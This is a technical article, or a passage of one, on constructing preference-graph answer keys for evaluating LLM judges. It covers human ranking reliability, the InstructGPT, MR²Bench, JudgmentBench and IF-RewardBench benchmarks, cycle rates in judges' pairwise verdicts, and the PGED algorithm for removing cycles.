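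Repeatability is an advantage of scripts, but a weaker one for judge models. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time. But it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders, so its labels would often be wrong.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations may not always be a reliable ground truth either, and that judges trained on them inherit their biases. Choosing between human labels and labels from scripts or models therefore means choosing between different kinds of error, and the kind of error matters more than the number of errors.

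Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong at random. A judge that is truly right on 90% of pairs will score 86.8%, and one that is right on 80% will score 77.6%. The better judge still leads by 9.2 points. For comparisons like this one, it is enough to check a sample of the labels and confirm that the error rate is low.

Now suppose the same 4% are wrong because the model that made the labels is biased towards a certain style. A judge with the same bias will be marked right on those items and an accurate judge marked wrong, so the biased judge can score higher even if it is several points less accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes judge models' errors as systematic in this way, with biases towards certain positions and sensitivity to prompt wording. It also notes that most evaluation pipelines treat the models' verdicts as ground truth or apply only rough corrections.

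Checking every edge is most valuable when errors are systematic or when the judges' scores are close. On RewardBench, the top judges in Norman and colleagues' tests matched about 94% to 96% of the labels, so a few wrong labels in a hundred could change which judge ranks first. A full check also removes bad edges. Wen and colleagues' reviewers rejected nearly 29% of the edges they saw. Checking a sample of 200 would have given roughly that rate but left the doubtful edges in the answer key.

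The cost of human checks is manageable if people check only the edges that the test uses. At IF-RewardBench's price of about $1.64 per edge, checking all the edges implied by PPE's instruction-following labels would cost about $215,000 if half the responses to each prompt were correct. Checking only the 2,560 pairs that Frick and colleagues drew from those edges would cost about $4,200.

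## Orders that people give directly: InstructGPT, MR²Bench-Image and JudgmentBench

Most of the edges described so far come from checks on separate requirements. People can also judge whole responses and decide for themselves how much each strength and weakness matters, which can settle trade-offs that the Pareto rule leaves undecided. But the resulting edge doesn't show why the person preferred one response to the other.

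### InstructGPT: one ranking becomes many pairs

OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to label responses. To collect comparisons faster than one pair at a time, they showed each labeller 4 to 9 responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They encouraged labellers to tie responses of similar quality, but dropped the tied pairs in training.

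Each ranking produced between 6 and 36 edges. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They explain that pairs from one ranking are highly correlated. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model would train on it eight times in one pass.

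They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training this way stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the model had to read each response only once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a later textbook, adds that without the averaging, a prompt with nine responses would have six times the weight of one with four, because it produces six times as many pairs.

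Error bars for a benchmark built from rankings should use the number of rankings as the sample size, not the number of edges, because the edges from one ranking overlap so much.

The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Members of a separate group, who hadn't taken the screening test or labelled any training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high", but two people guessing would agree on half the pairs if neither used ties. Correcting for this gives the first group a kappa of about 0.45, compared with 0.67 in the first round of IF-RewardBench.

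If each pair has a right answer and labellers make mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that each labeller is right about 84% of the time, since 0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726. About one in six edges from a single labeller would then be wrong. Where there is no right answer, the disagreement reflects different tastes.

Disagreement between labellers limits how well any judge can score against one person's rankings. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on rankings from four fifths of their labellers and tested them on rankings from the rest. The models predicted the held-out labellers' preferences 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

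People who rank whole responses still need a standard, and here it came from the instructions. Labellers had to put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. A very useful response with a small factual error could therefore rank above a dull but accurate one in the training data and below it in the evaluations.

### MR²Bench-Image: people rank eight responses

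Rankings can also serve directly as an answer key. Yang, Ma and colleagues released MR²Bench-Image in April 2026 with *You Only Judge Once*. They summarised its 240 prompts about images from real users' conversations with a model on a public website. The prompts are split equally between general questions about a picture, visual reasoning and safety. Eight models, from GPT-5 to the small LLaVA-7B, responded to each prompt, and people ranked all eight responses from best to worst.

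Each ranking gives 28 edges, so the benchmark has 6,720 in total. For the test sets, Yang, Ma and colleagues randomly drew four of the eight responses to each prompt and kept their order. They score a judge by whether it picks the best of the four, which depends on only three edges per prompt, or 720 in all. They also report pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau for their video benchmark, but not for this one. Their results therefore don't show how well judges order the other three responses.

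GPT-5 picked the best response in 87.1% of the sets, compared with 72.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65.0% for the best open model. But GPT-5 also wrote one of the eight responses to every prompt, and that response should appear in about half of the sets. If people often ranked GPT-5's responses first, a bias towards its own writing would raise its score. The paper doesn't report how often each model came first, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead reflects better judgment. IF-RewardBench avoids this problem by using a single model to write all the responses to each instruction.

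### What a ranking form can hide

A ranking form can't record a cycle, because a list can't place A above B, B above C and C above A. The recorded order is therefore consistent even if the person's preferences contain a cycle.

This is a strong restriction, because only about one in 6,700 of the possible ways to answer the 28 pairs among eight responses is a ranking. Even a person who ordered the eight responses at random would produce a graph without cycles, whereas answering every pair at random would almost certainly produce at least one.

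Careful people can have cyclic preferences too. OpenAI's instructions for the final InstructGPT evaluations contain a rule that can create them. In most cases, labellers had to prefer the more truthful or harmless response. But if the other response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject wasn't high-stakes, they had to prefer the more helpful one. Consider three responses to a low-stakes question:

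| Response | Factual errors | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | low |
| B | one small error | medium |
| C | several small errors | high |

Suppose each step up in helpfulness counts as "much more helpful", and each step down in accuracy as "slightly less truthful". Then B beats A, and C beats B. But C is much less truthful than A, so the exception doesn't apply and A beats C, which completes a cycle. A labeller filling in a ranking form has to break the rule for at least one pair, and the finished ranking doesn't show which.

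The form also prevents cycles only within one person's ranking. Suppose three people rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that this is a long-established result in social choice theory, the study of group decisions. Yang, Ma and colleagues found cycles in their video benchmark, where many people compared separate pairs.

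For MR²Bench-Image, the paper doesn't report how many people ranked the responses to each prompt, how closely they agreed, how disagreements were settled or whether the form allowed ties. It describes the result as a "complete ground-truth ordering", which suggests that the form didn't allow ties. If so, two equally good responses still received an edge between them. A simple check would be to have the same people compare some of the pairs separately a few weeks later, and to have other people rank a sample again.

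Tests of judge models show that such a check could matter. Yang, Ma and colleagues had models choose the best of four responses either through six separate comparisons or from all four at once. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways (87.1% and 87.5%). But InternVL3-78B, a large open model, fell from 65.0% with comparisons to 52.1% when given all four at once, while Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 60.8% to 67.5%. People may be more consistent between the two methods than these models, but the paper has no similar test for its annotators.

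### JudgmentBench: comparisons against rubrics

Separate comparisons at least allow contradictions to appear. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well they work compared with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that add or subtract points. They used 30 tasks from a private collection of commercial legal work from Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to draft questions for a first interview with a client.

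Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Its prompt set a level of "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. Each document had the same level for all six, so the researchers had an intended order that didn't depend on either grading method.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with the task's rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so none used both on the same documents. Snorkel AI, which recruited 40 of the lawyers, is therefore wrong to say in its summary, *JudgmentBench* (2026), that the scores and preferences came from the same experts on the same items.

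Yang, Chen and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task into one order per method, and compared each order with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation. For three levels without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − (Σ d²) / 4

Here d is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank it received. The correct order scores 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The number of tasks with each pair of levels in the intended order shows the same gap:

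| Intended order | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Excellent above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Guessing would get about 15 of 30, so the pooled rubric scores did little better than chance.

The difference between the correlations is 0.758, with a 95% interval from 0.494 to 1.021. The upper end can exceed 1 because correlations can be negative. Even the lower end is a large difference. But the researchers calculated the interval by resampling the lawyers and the tasks each had completed, so it mainly reflects chance in who took part and what they judged. It doesn't measure how the difference might change with other kinds of legal work, other rubrics or another way of creating quality levels.

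Single judgments were much less reliable than the pooled results. A single comparison favoured the higher-level document 66.9% of the time, and a pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and judges independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, which is close to the 82 of 90 in the table. The correlation of 0.908 therefore describes the pooled judgments of a panel of lawyers. If a preference graph took each edge from one lawyer's comparison, about a third of its edges would contradict the intended order.

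*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on grading legal answers and describes a similar effect in a 1968 study of 17 American law professors. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17 professors' grades.

### When comparisons save time

A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score 4.73 minutes. But the number of pairs grows faster than the number of documents. If those times stayed the same, comparing every pair would take longer than using a rubric for larger sets:

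| Documents | All comparisons | All rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 6 | 29 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 8 | 54 minutes | 38 minutes |

The finding that comparisons take less than half the time doesn't apply to a graph of eight responses with every pair compared. The lawyers might speed up as they came to know the documents, though, and a well-chosen subset of pairs could be enough.

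### Is the intended order a fair standard?

The intended order has the clear advantage of not favouring lawyers' comparisons or rubric scores, because it was taken from neither. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience also confirmed that the differences between levels were realistic.

However, the levels record what Claude was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote. When GPT-5.4 compared documents from neighbouring levels, it preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. The researchers kept the differences subtle so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy. Some "excellent" documents may therefore be no better than the "good" ones they were paired with, and a lawyer who preferred the "good" one may have been right.

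Length is a bigger problem. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and the typical "excellent" document was about twice as long as the "intermediate" one. Picking the longer document every time would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did.

To measure the effect of length, Yang, Chen and colleagues reversed the length difference in 300 pairs and had 12 of the lawyers judge them again. They left each "excellent" document unchanged, while Claude rewrote the lower-level one to be longer than it by about as much as it had been shorter. The share of lawyers' choices favouring the "excellent" document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

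The researchers separate the two effects with a simple model, in which L is the effect of being longer and Q is everything else:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two thirds of the original advantage over guessing is associated with length. If the documents were equally long, lawyers would choose the "excellent" one about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the figures come from different sets of pairs and the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the new documents. Comparisons may have a much smaller advantage over rubrics when length doesn't help identify the better document.

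The model can't show that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal document may cover more risks and exceptions, and rewriting the weaker documents may have improved them in other ways. The results by experience are another reason to doubt the intended order as a standard. If it were a good measure of legal quality, more experienced lawyers should match it more often. But in comparisons, lawyers with up to seven years of practice matched it about 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more matched it 56% of the time. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. Senior lawyers may also have been less impressed by length, or have had a different idea of good work.

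The same doubt applies to the judge models. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of comparisons, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. This is weak evidence that the model judges legal work better than lawyers do, because ranking the responses by word count alone would match the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

### Why the rubrics did badly

Yang, Chen and colleagues compared the lawyers' scores on individual criteria and found that documents from different levels received the same points about three quarters of the time. The "excellent" document received more points than the "intermediate" one in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria concerned one of the six qualities in Claude's prompt, but most of these were about completeness. If a criterion gives a point for mentioning a contract term, a document can't score higher on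 it by analyzing that term more deeply.

The rubrics' deductions also caused problems in GPT-5.4's scoring. From "intermediate" to "excellent", the average points awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the total fell slightly. One likely reason is that longer documents offer more places to find faults. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. For the lawyers, removing the deductions raised this figure only from 57% to 63%, so deductions don't explain most of the lawyers' poor results.

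### Why checklists helped elsewhere

In the tests by Wen and colleagues, judge models ranked responses better with a checklist than without one. The result was similar on *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions from 75 fields. Experts compared pairs of answers, and judge models agreed with their preferences more often when the models also used rubrics.

| Benchmark | Responses | Source of the right order | What worked better |
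|---|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | responses to instructions with explicit requirements | checks on the same checklist | using the checklist |
| ResearchQA | answers to scholarly questions | experts' preferences | comparing with a rubric |
| JudgmentBench | legal documents | quality level in the writer's prompt | comparing without a rubric |

The difference between human and model graders doesn't explain the conflict. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested eight judge models, and all of them matched the intended order more often when they compared responses than when they scored them with a rubric.

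The task probably matters more. An instruction to write at most 500 words contains its own criterion, while much of what makes legal advice good is hard to list in advance. But rubrics helped with scholarly answers, whose qualities are also hard to list.

The way IF-RewardBench sets the correct ranking explains much of its result. Its edges come from checking responses against a checklist, so a judge given that checklist has the exact criteria that determined the edges. In JudgmentBench, the correct order came from a prompt that the graders never saw, and the rubrics were written earlier for another purpose. ResearchQA fits this explanation less well because its standard was experts' preferences between whole answers, though the experts also rated how well answers covered the rubric, which may have influenced their preferences.

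ResearchQA combined a rubric with a comparison, whereas the lawyers in JudgmentBench had to use one or the other. Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest letting a rubric guide the comparison in future work. This could also make an edge easier to check. Nagl argues for rubrics in law exams partly because students can see how a grader applied each criterion and challenge the result. Someone who thinks an edge is wrong can't do that if the grader recorded only a preference.

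The most likely explanation is therefore that JudgmentBench's rubrics match its intended order poorly, and a standard that rewards length makes the problem worse. Researchers could test this by writing new rubrics that reward depth and nuance, and applying both methods to documents of equal length. If the gap nearly disappeared, the original rubrics and the difference in length would explain it. If it remained, the case for taking edges from whole-document comparisons would be much stronger.

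## How often judge models contradict themselves

Contradictory preferences show up in separate comparisons but not in a ranking form. Many judge models compare responses two at a time, so researchers can count how often their choices form a cycle. Published rates range from a few percent to more than 80%, but much of that range comes from differences in what the studies count.

### Three ways to count cycles

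Suppose a judge compares five responses in all ten possible pairs. A beats the other four, and E loses to the other four. In between, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall, who also devised Kendall's tau, and Bernard Babington Smith published a formula that counts cycles of three from the number of wins w of each response:

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − (1/2) × Σ wᵢ²

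A has four wins; B, C and D have two each; and E has none. The squares add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 28, so the formula gives 15 − 14 = 1.

The count works because in any three responses that don't form a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. A response with w wins is that one in w(w − 1)/2 triples, which gives six triples for A and one each for B, C and D. That accounts for nine of the ten triples, so the tenth must be a cycle. Counting triples also detects longer cycles, because when every pair has an edge, any longer cycle contains three responses that form a cycle.

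The same graph gives three very different rates:

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Triples that form a cycle | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Responses caught in a cycle | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Graphs with at least one cycle | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The percentage of responses that are in a cycle can be high even when a judge makes only one mistake. Suppose a judge compares every pair of seven responses correctly, except that it prefers the worst response to the best. Only one of its 21 comparisons is wrong, and 5 of the 35 triples (14%) form a cycle, but 100% of the responses are in at least one cycle.

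### What guessing would produce

There are n! ways to rank n responses and 2^(n(n − 1)/2) ways to answer all the pairs. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would therefore avoid cycles with probability:

P(no cycle) = n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2)

This is 75% for three responses but only about 0.015% for eight. Coin flips would produce these rates on the three measures:

| Responses per graph | Triples that form a cycle | Responses caught in a cycle | Graphs with a cycle |
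|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% | 88% |
| 7 | 25% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 25% | 98% | 99.98% |

A contradiction rate of 22%, if measured over triples, is therefore close to the rate that guessing would produce, while a rate of 68%, if measured over responses in graphs of seven, is well below the guessing rate for that measure.

### The published rates

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared responses from three models at a time to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, and they averaged the results. Its judgments formed a cycle on 3.98% of instructions when the first model was clearly better than the second and the second clearly better than the third, and on 8.45% when the three were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions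 regardless of the gaps in quality, which is only slightly more consistent than choosing at random.

These cycles mostly cancelled out over many instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences among 20 models contained no cycles. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, but a preference graph covers a single instruction, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

Llama 3 judges contradicted themselves at similar rates on UltraFeedback, another collection of instructions and responses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found contradictions in 10.8% of samples with the 8B version and 7.6% with the 70B version.

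For questions that need a long explanation, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rates. When Qwen2.5-Max compared seven models' responses to AlpacaEval instructions, 67.96% of the responses were in cyclic groups, which are sets where a path of edges leads from each response to every other. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the figure was 81.51%.

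| Study | Judge | Rate | What it counts | Rate for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | instructions, with three responses each | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | instructions, with three responses each | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues | three judges | 4.7% to 15.3% | triples, possibly without some that can't form a cycle | 25% to 50% |
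| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | 68.0% | responses in cyclic groups, with seven per graph | at least 96% |

These figures don't show that Qwen2.5-Max contradicts itself eight or more times as often as GPT-4-Turbo. A graph of seven responses has 35 triples, so three cyclic triples make a rate of 8.6%, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo's highest. But three cyclic triples always involve at least five of the seven responses, or 71%. If GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were spread evenly over graphs of seven, it could therefore look slightly worse than Qwen2.5-Max on Yu and colleagues' measure.

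Ties push that measure up further. Yu and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders, but when the verdict changed with the order, they drew edges in both directions. Suppose a judge always prefers A to B, but its verdicts on C against A and C against B change with the order. C may be close to both, and the judge's one clear preference doesn't contradict anything. But a path runs from A to B to C and back to A, so all three responses count as part of a cycle. Yu and colleagues leave out a group only if every pair in it is tied.

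Jahan and colleagues calculate their cycle rates without the triples they call "not testable", in which the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, for instance because B beats both A and C. Leaving these triples out raises the rates, and guessing would produce cycles in a third to a half of the remaining triples.

The studies also use different instructions and sets of models. The choice of models has a large effect in Xu and colleagues' results, where the GPT-4-Turbo figures more than double between easy and hard sets. Comparisons within one study are safer, such as GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4o with Gemini-2.5-flash.

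### Where the contradictions come from

Position bias is the easiest cause of contradictions to demonstrate. Suppose a judge always picks the first response in a pair. If the pairs appear as A and B, then B and C, then C and A, its choices form a cycle. If the last pair appears as A and C instead, its choices form the consistent ranking A, B, C, which is just as meaningless.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles on instructions where its preferences depended more on the order of the responses. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results gave GPT-4-Turbo 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing each pair in a random order, but gave GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly more. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the responses never changed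 its choice, so position bias can't be the only cause.

Nearly equal responses are another source of contradictions. Yu and colleagues compare them to neighbouring shades on a scale from yellow to orange, which people can hardly tell apart. A judge that has to choose between such responses may decide each pair on something irrelevant, so its choices may be inconsistent with one another. This would explain why GPT-4-Turbo's cycles became more common as the models became more alike.

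Tripathi and colleagues found that judges rarely call two responses equal when comparing them directly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, and asked it to judge only how well each response followed them. The prompt allowed ties, but the model declared one in only 3.2% of comparisons. When it scored the responses one at a time, it gave both the same score in 93.2% of cases. On a separate set of conversations, rewriting the losing response in a more confident, elaborate or flattering style reversed about 35% of the judges' pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores.

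Encouraging ties did not reduce contradictions in either study that tried it. Xu and colleagues found more cycles and more position bias when GPT-4-Turbo could declare a tie. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the share of responses in cyclic groups rose from 68% to 77% for Qwen2.5-Max, though part of that increase may come from how their measure treats ties.

Conflicting criteria can produce a cycle even if a judge makes no mistakes. Yu and colleagues give an example with three qualities, here ranked from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

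| Response | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the judge prefers whichever response is better on two of the three qualities, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The judge has applied one rule consistently and still can't rank the responses. The Pareto rule would leave all three pairs undecided.

A judge may also change its criteria from one comparison to the next. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, suspect that this happens when judges write out their reasoning before they choose. They had ten models compare summaries of news articles and checked random sets of five summaries for cycles. With written reasoning, the share of sets without a cycle fell for all ten models, for example from 95.1% to 64.7% for Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues also found more cycles when GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning,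 although reasoning reduced its position bias. Giving it a checklist reduced cycles slightly. All of these models predate the current practice of training models to reason at length, so the effect may not hold for newer judges.

Scoring each response separately usually rules out cycles, but Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, point out an exception. A judge model assigns a probability to every possible score, and preferring whichever of two responses is more likely to get the higher score can produce a cycle. Suppose A's score is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A outscores B in five of the nine possible combinations, B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five. Comparing average scores avoids the cycle and correctly shows a three-way tie at 5.

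### Random error or several real orders

If a cycle comes from random error, we can remove it by running the judge many times and taking the majority on each pair. This can fail if the judge switches between several consistent orders, because the majority preferences can still form a cycle, as they can when three people rank the same options differently. In that case, more runs make the cycle more certain instead of removing it.

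*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, from September 2026, argues that many contradictions are of this second kind. It tests seven open models on jokes, city populations, half-lives of radioactive isotopes and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each task has 50 items, and each model compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four prompts.

The test relies on a condition that must hold if the judge has a single order and every choice adds independent random error. If the judge usually prefers A to B and B to C, then:

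P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

For example, a judge that prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. With a limited number of runs, some violations occur by chance, so the study simulates how many a single noisy ranking would produce. The models violated the condition more often than this on every task with published results, even when the prompt and the order of the items stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

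The study then fits a model with up to five orders to each set of choices. If the judge uses order k with probability πₖ, the probability that it prefers A to B is:

P(A over B) = Σ πₖ × Pₖ(A over B)

Using several preference orders predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as using a single order in most cases, with the largest improvements on moral dilemmas and half-lives. Human votes on the moral dilemmas also split into different orders. One that prioritizes children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the choices, and one that prioritizes doctors and executives accounted for 26%. Both orders are defensible, so treating the disagreement as random error would lose information.

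A model's several orders can reflect confusion rather than several defensible opinions. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third by population in two of its orders and 41st in its main one. This is persistent confusion about Denver, because population has a right answer.

The mixture of orders also leaves much unexplained. For eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one order, although the earlier test had ruled out a single order with independent errors. The errors may be linked, for instance if a model misjudges an item only when comparing it with certain others. The study acknowledges that it can't distinguish linked errors from multiple orders, and that it has no independent evidence that the orders it finds exist inside the models.

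These items were not responses to an instruction, so we don't know how many of the cycles in preference graphs have the same cause. Results from the newest models in the study suggest that the proportion depends on the task. For Qwen 3.6 35B, released in April 2026, violations beyond random error were almost absent on city populations but common on moral dilemmas. Judging the tone of a response may be more like judging the dilemmas, and checking a word limit may be more like comparing populations. If a judge has several reasonable orders, the safest edges are those that are the same in every order.

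### Consistent but wrong

Cycles show only that a judge's choices contradict each other. A judge that ranks responses by length never produces a cycle, but it does no better than chance on IF-RewardBench.

A short calculation shows how many errors a low cycle rate can hide. Suppose three responses have a true order, and the judge gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the others. It produces a cycle if it gets only the pair of first and last wrong, or if it gets only that pair right. The total probability is:

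P(cycle) = p × p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p)

GPT-4o matched human preferences on 69% of pairs in Jahan and colleagues' tests. If the other 31% were independent errors, about 21% of triples would form a cycle, but only 4.7% did. Independent errors alone would produce that rate if the judge were right on about 95% of pairs. Most of GPT-4o's disagreement with people therefore seems systematic, caused either by stable biases or by a consistent standard of quality that differs from theirs.

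Length may be part of that pattern. GPT-4o, which had the fewest cycles, chose the longer answer in 59% of its disagreements with people, compared with 54% for Llama-4-Scout, which had more than twice as many cycles. All three judges agreed with people 68% to 69% of the time, although Gemini-2.5-flash's cycle rate was more than three times GPT-4o's.

The comparisons of summaries in *Aligning with Logic* separate consistency from accuracy even more clearly:

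| Judge | Sets of five without a cycle | Same choice after swapping the order | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 78.1% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 93.1% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 with written reasoning | 79.4% | 76.1% | 74.9% |

Guessing would leave only 12% of the sets without a cycle, and Mistral-7B did far better than that. But its choice changed on 40% of pairs when the summaries swapped places, and it agreed with people about ten percentage points less often than Gemma-2-9B, which had almost the same cycle rate. If the pairs appeared in a fixed order, position bias could even have reduced the number of cycles in Mistral-7B's rankings. Written reasoning made DeepSeek-chat-v2 slightly more accurate but much less consistent.

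Consistency is still worth measuring, because a high cycle rate is good evidence that something is wrong with a judge. In that study, models with fewer cycles also gave more stable answers when they judged the same pair repeatedly. A low cycle rate mainly rules out random error.

Yu and colleagues tested the effects of training a judge to be more consistent. They collected comparisons from Qwen2.5-Max and ranked the responses within each cyclic group by their number of wins. They then discarded every comparison that disagreed with this ranking, about a fifth of the data. In the example with five responses, B, C and D have two wins each, so the method treats them as tied and drops all three comparisons between them.

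Copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the filtered data placed 50.50% of responses in cyclic groups, compared with 64.28% for copies trained on all of it. Discarding a random fifth of the data had little effect, so the improvement came from which comparisons the filter removed. Agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. It may not have had much room to rise, because the human annotators agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time. But the filter used only Qwen2.5-Max's choices, not human preferences, so the smaller models still learned any bias that Qwen2.5-Max applied consistently.

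## Removing cycles: PGED and the crowd judgments of MR²Bench-Video

A preference graph with cycles can't serve as ground truth for a full ranking, so when separate comparisons produce cycles, researchers have to drop some preferences. Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED) is an algorithm for choosing which ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* to combine the verdicts of several small judge models. The final version appeared at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026 as *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*. A month later, Yang, Ma and colleagues released MR²Bench-Video, the companion to their image benchmark. They used PGED to turn comparisons by more than a thousand crowdworkers into rankings.

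### How PGED works

PGED first adds up the judges' graphs. The weight of an edge in the combined graph is the number of votes for it:

w(A→B) = w₁(A→B) + w₂(A→B) + … + wₖ(A→B)

Here wᵢ(A→B) is 1 if judge i prefers A to B, and 0 if it prefers B or declares a tie. If two judges prefer C to A and a third prefers A to C, the combined graph contains the edges C→A with weight 2 and A→C with weight 1, which form a cycle.

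PGED then removes edges until no cycle is left, while trying to remove as little weight as possible. A set of edges whose removal breaks every cycle is called a feedback arc set. An easy way to find one is to put the responses in order and delete every edge that points backwards, since edges that all point forwards can't form a cycle. The problem is therefore to find the order whose backward edges have the least total weight. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses the smallest possible number of backward edges to measure how inconsistent a judge is.

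Nobody knows a method that always finds the best line quickly for large graphs, so Hu and colleagues build one greedily:

1. If a response has no outgoing edges, put it in the last free place.
2. If a response has no incoming edges, put it in the first free place.
3. If neither kind exists, take the response whose outgoing weight exceeds its incoming weight by the most, and put it in the first free place.

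Each response leaves the graph with all its edges once it has a place, and the steps repeat until the line is complete. For example, suppose three judges compare four responses:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 3–0 |
| B against C | 3–0 |
| A against C | 1–2 |
| A, B and C, each against D | 3–0 |

D has no wins, so it goes last. A, B and C each have at least one win and one loss among themselves. A has an outgoing weight of 4 and an incoming weight of 2, a difference of +2. The difference is 0 for B and −2 for C, so A goes first. With A placed, C has no remaining wins, so it goes third and B goes second. In the order A, B, C, D, the only backward edge is C→A. PGED removes it even though two of the three judges preferred C to A, because keeping it would mean overruling a unanimous vote.

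Finally, PGED ranks each response by the number of others it can reach along the remaining edges. A reaches three, B two, C one and D none.

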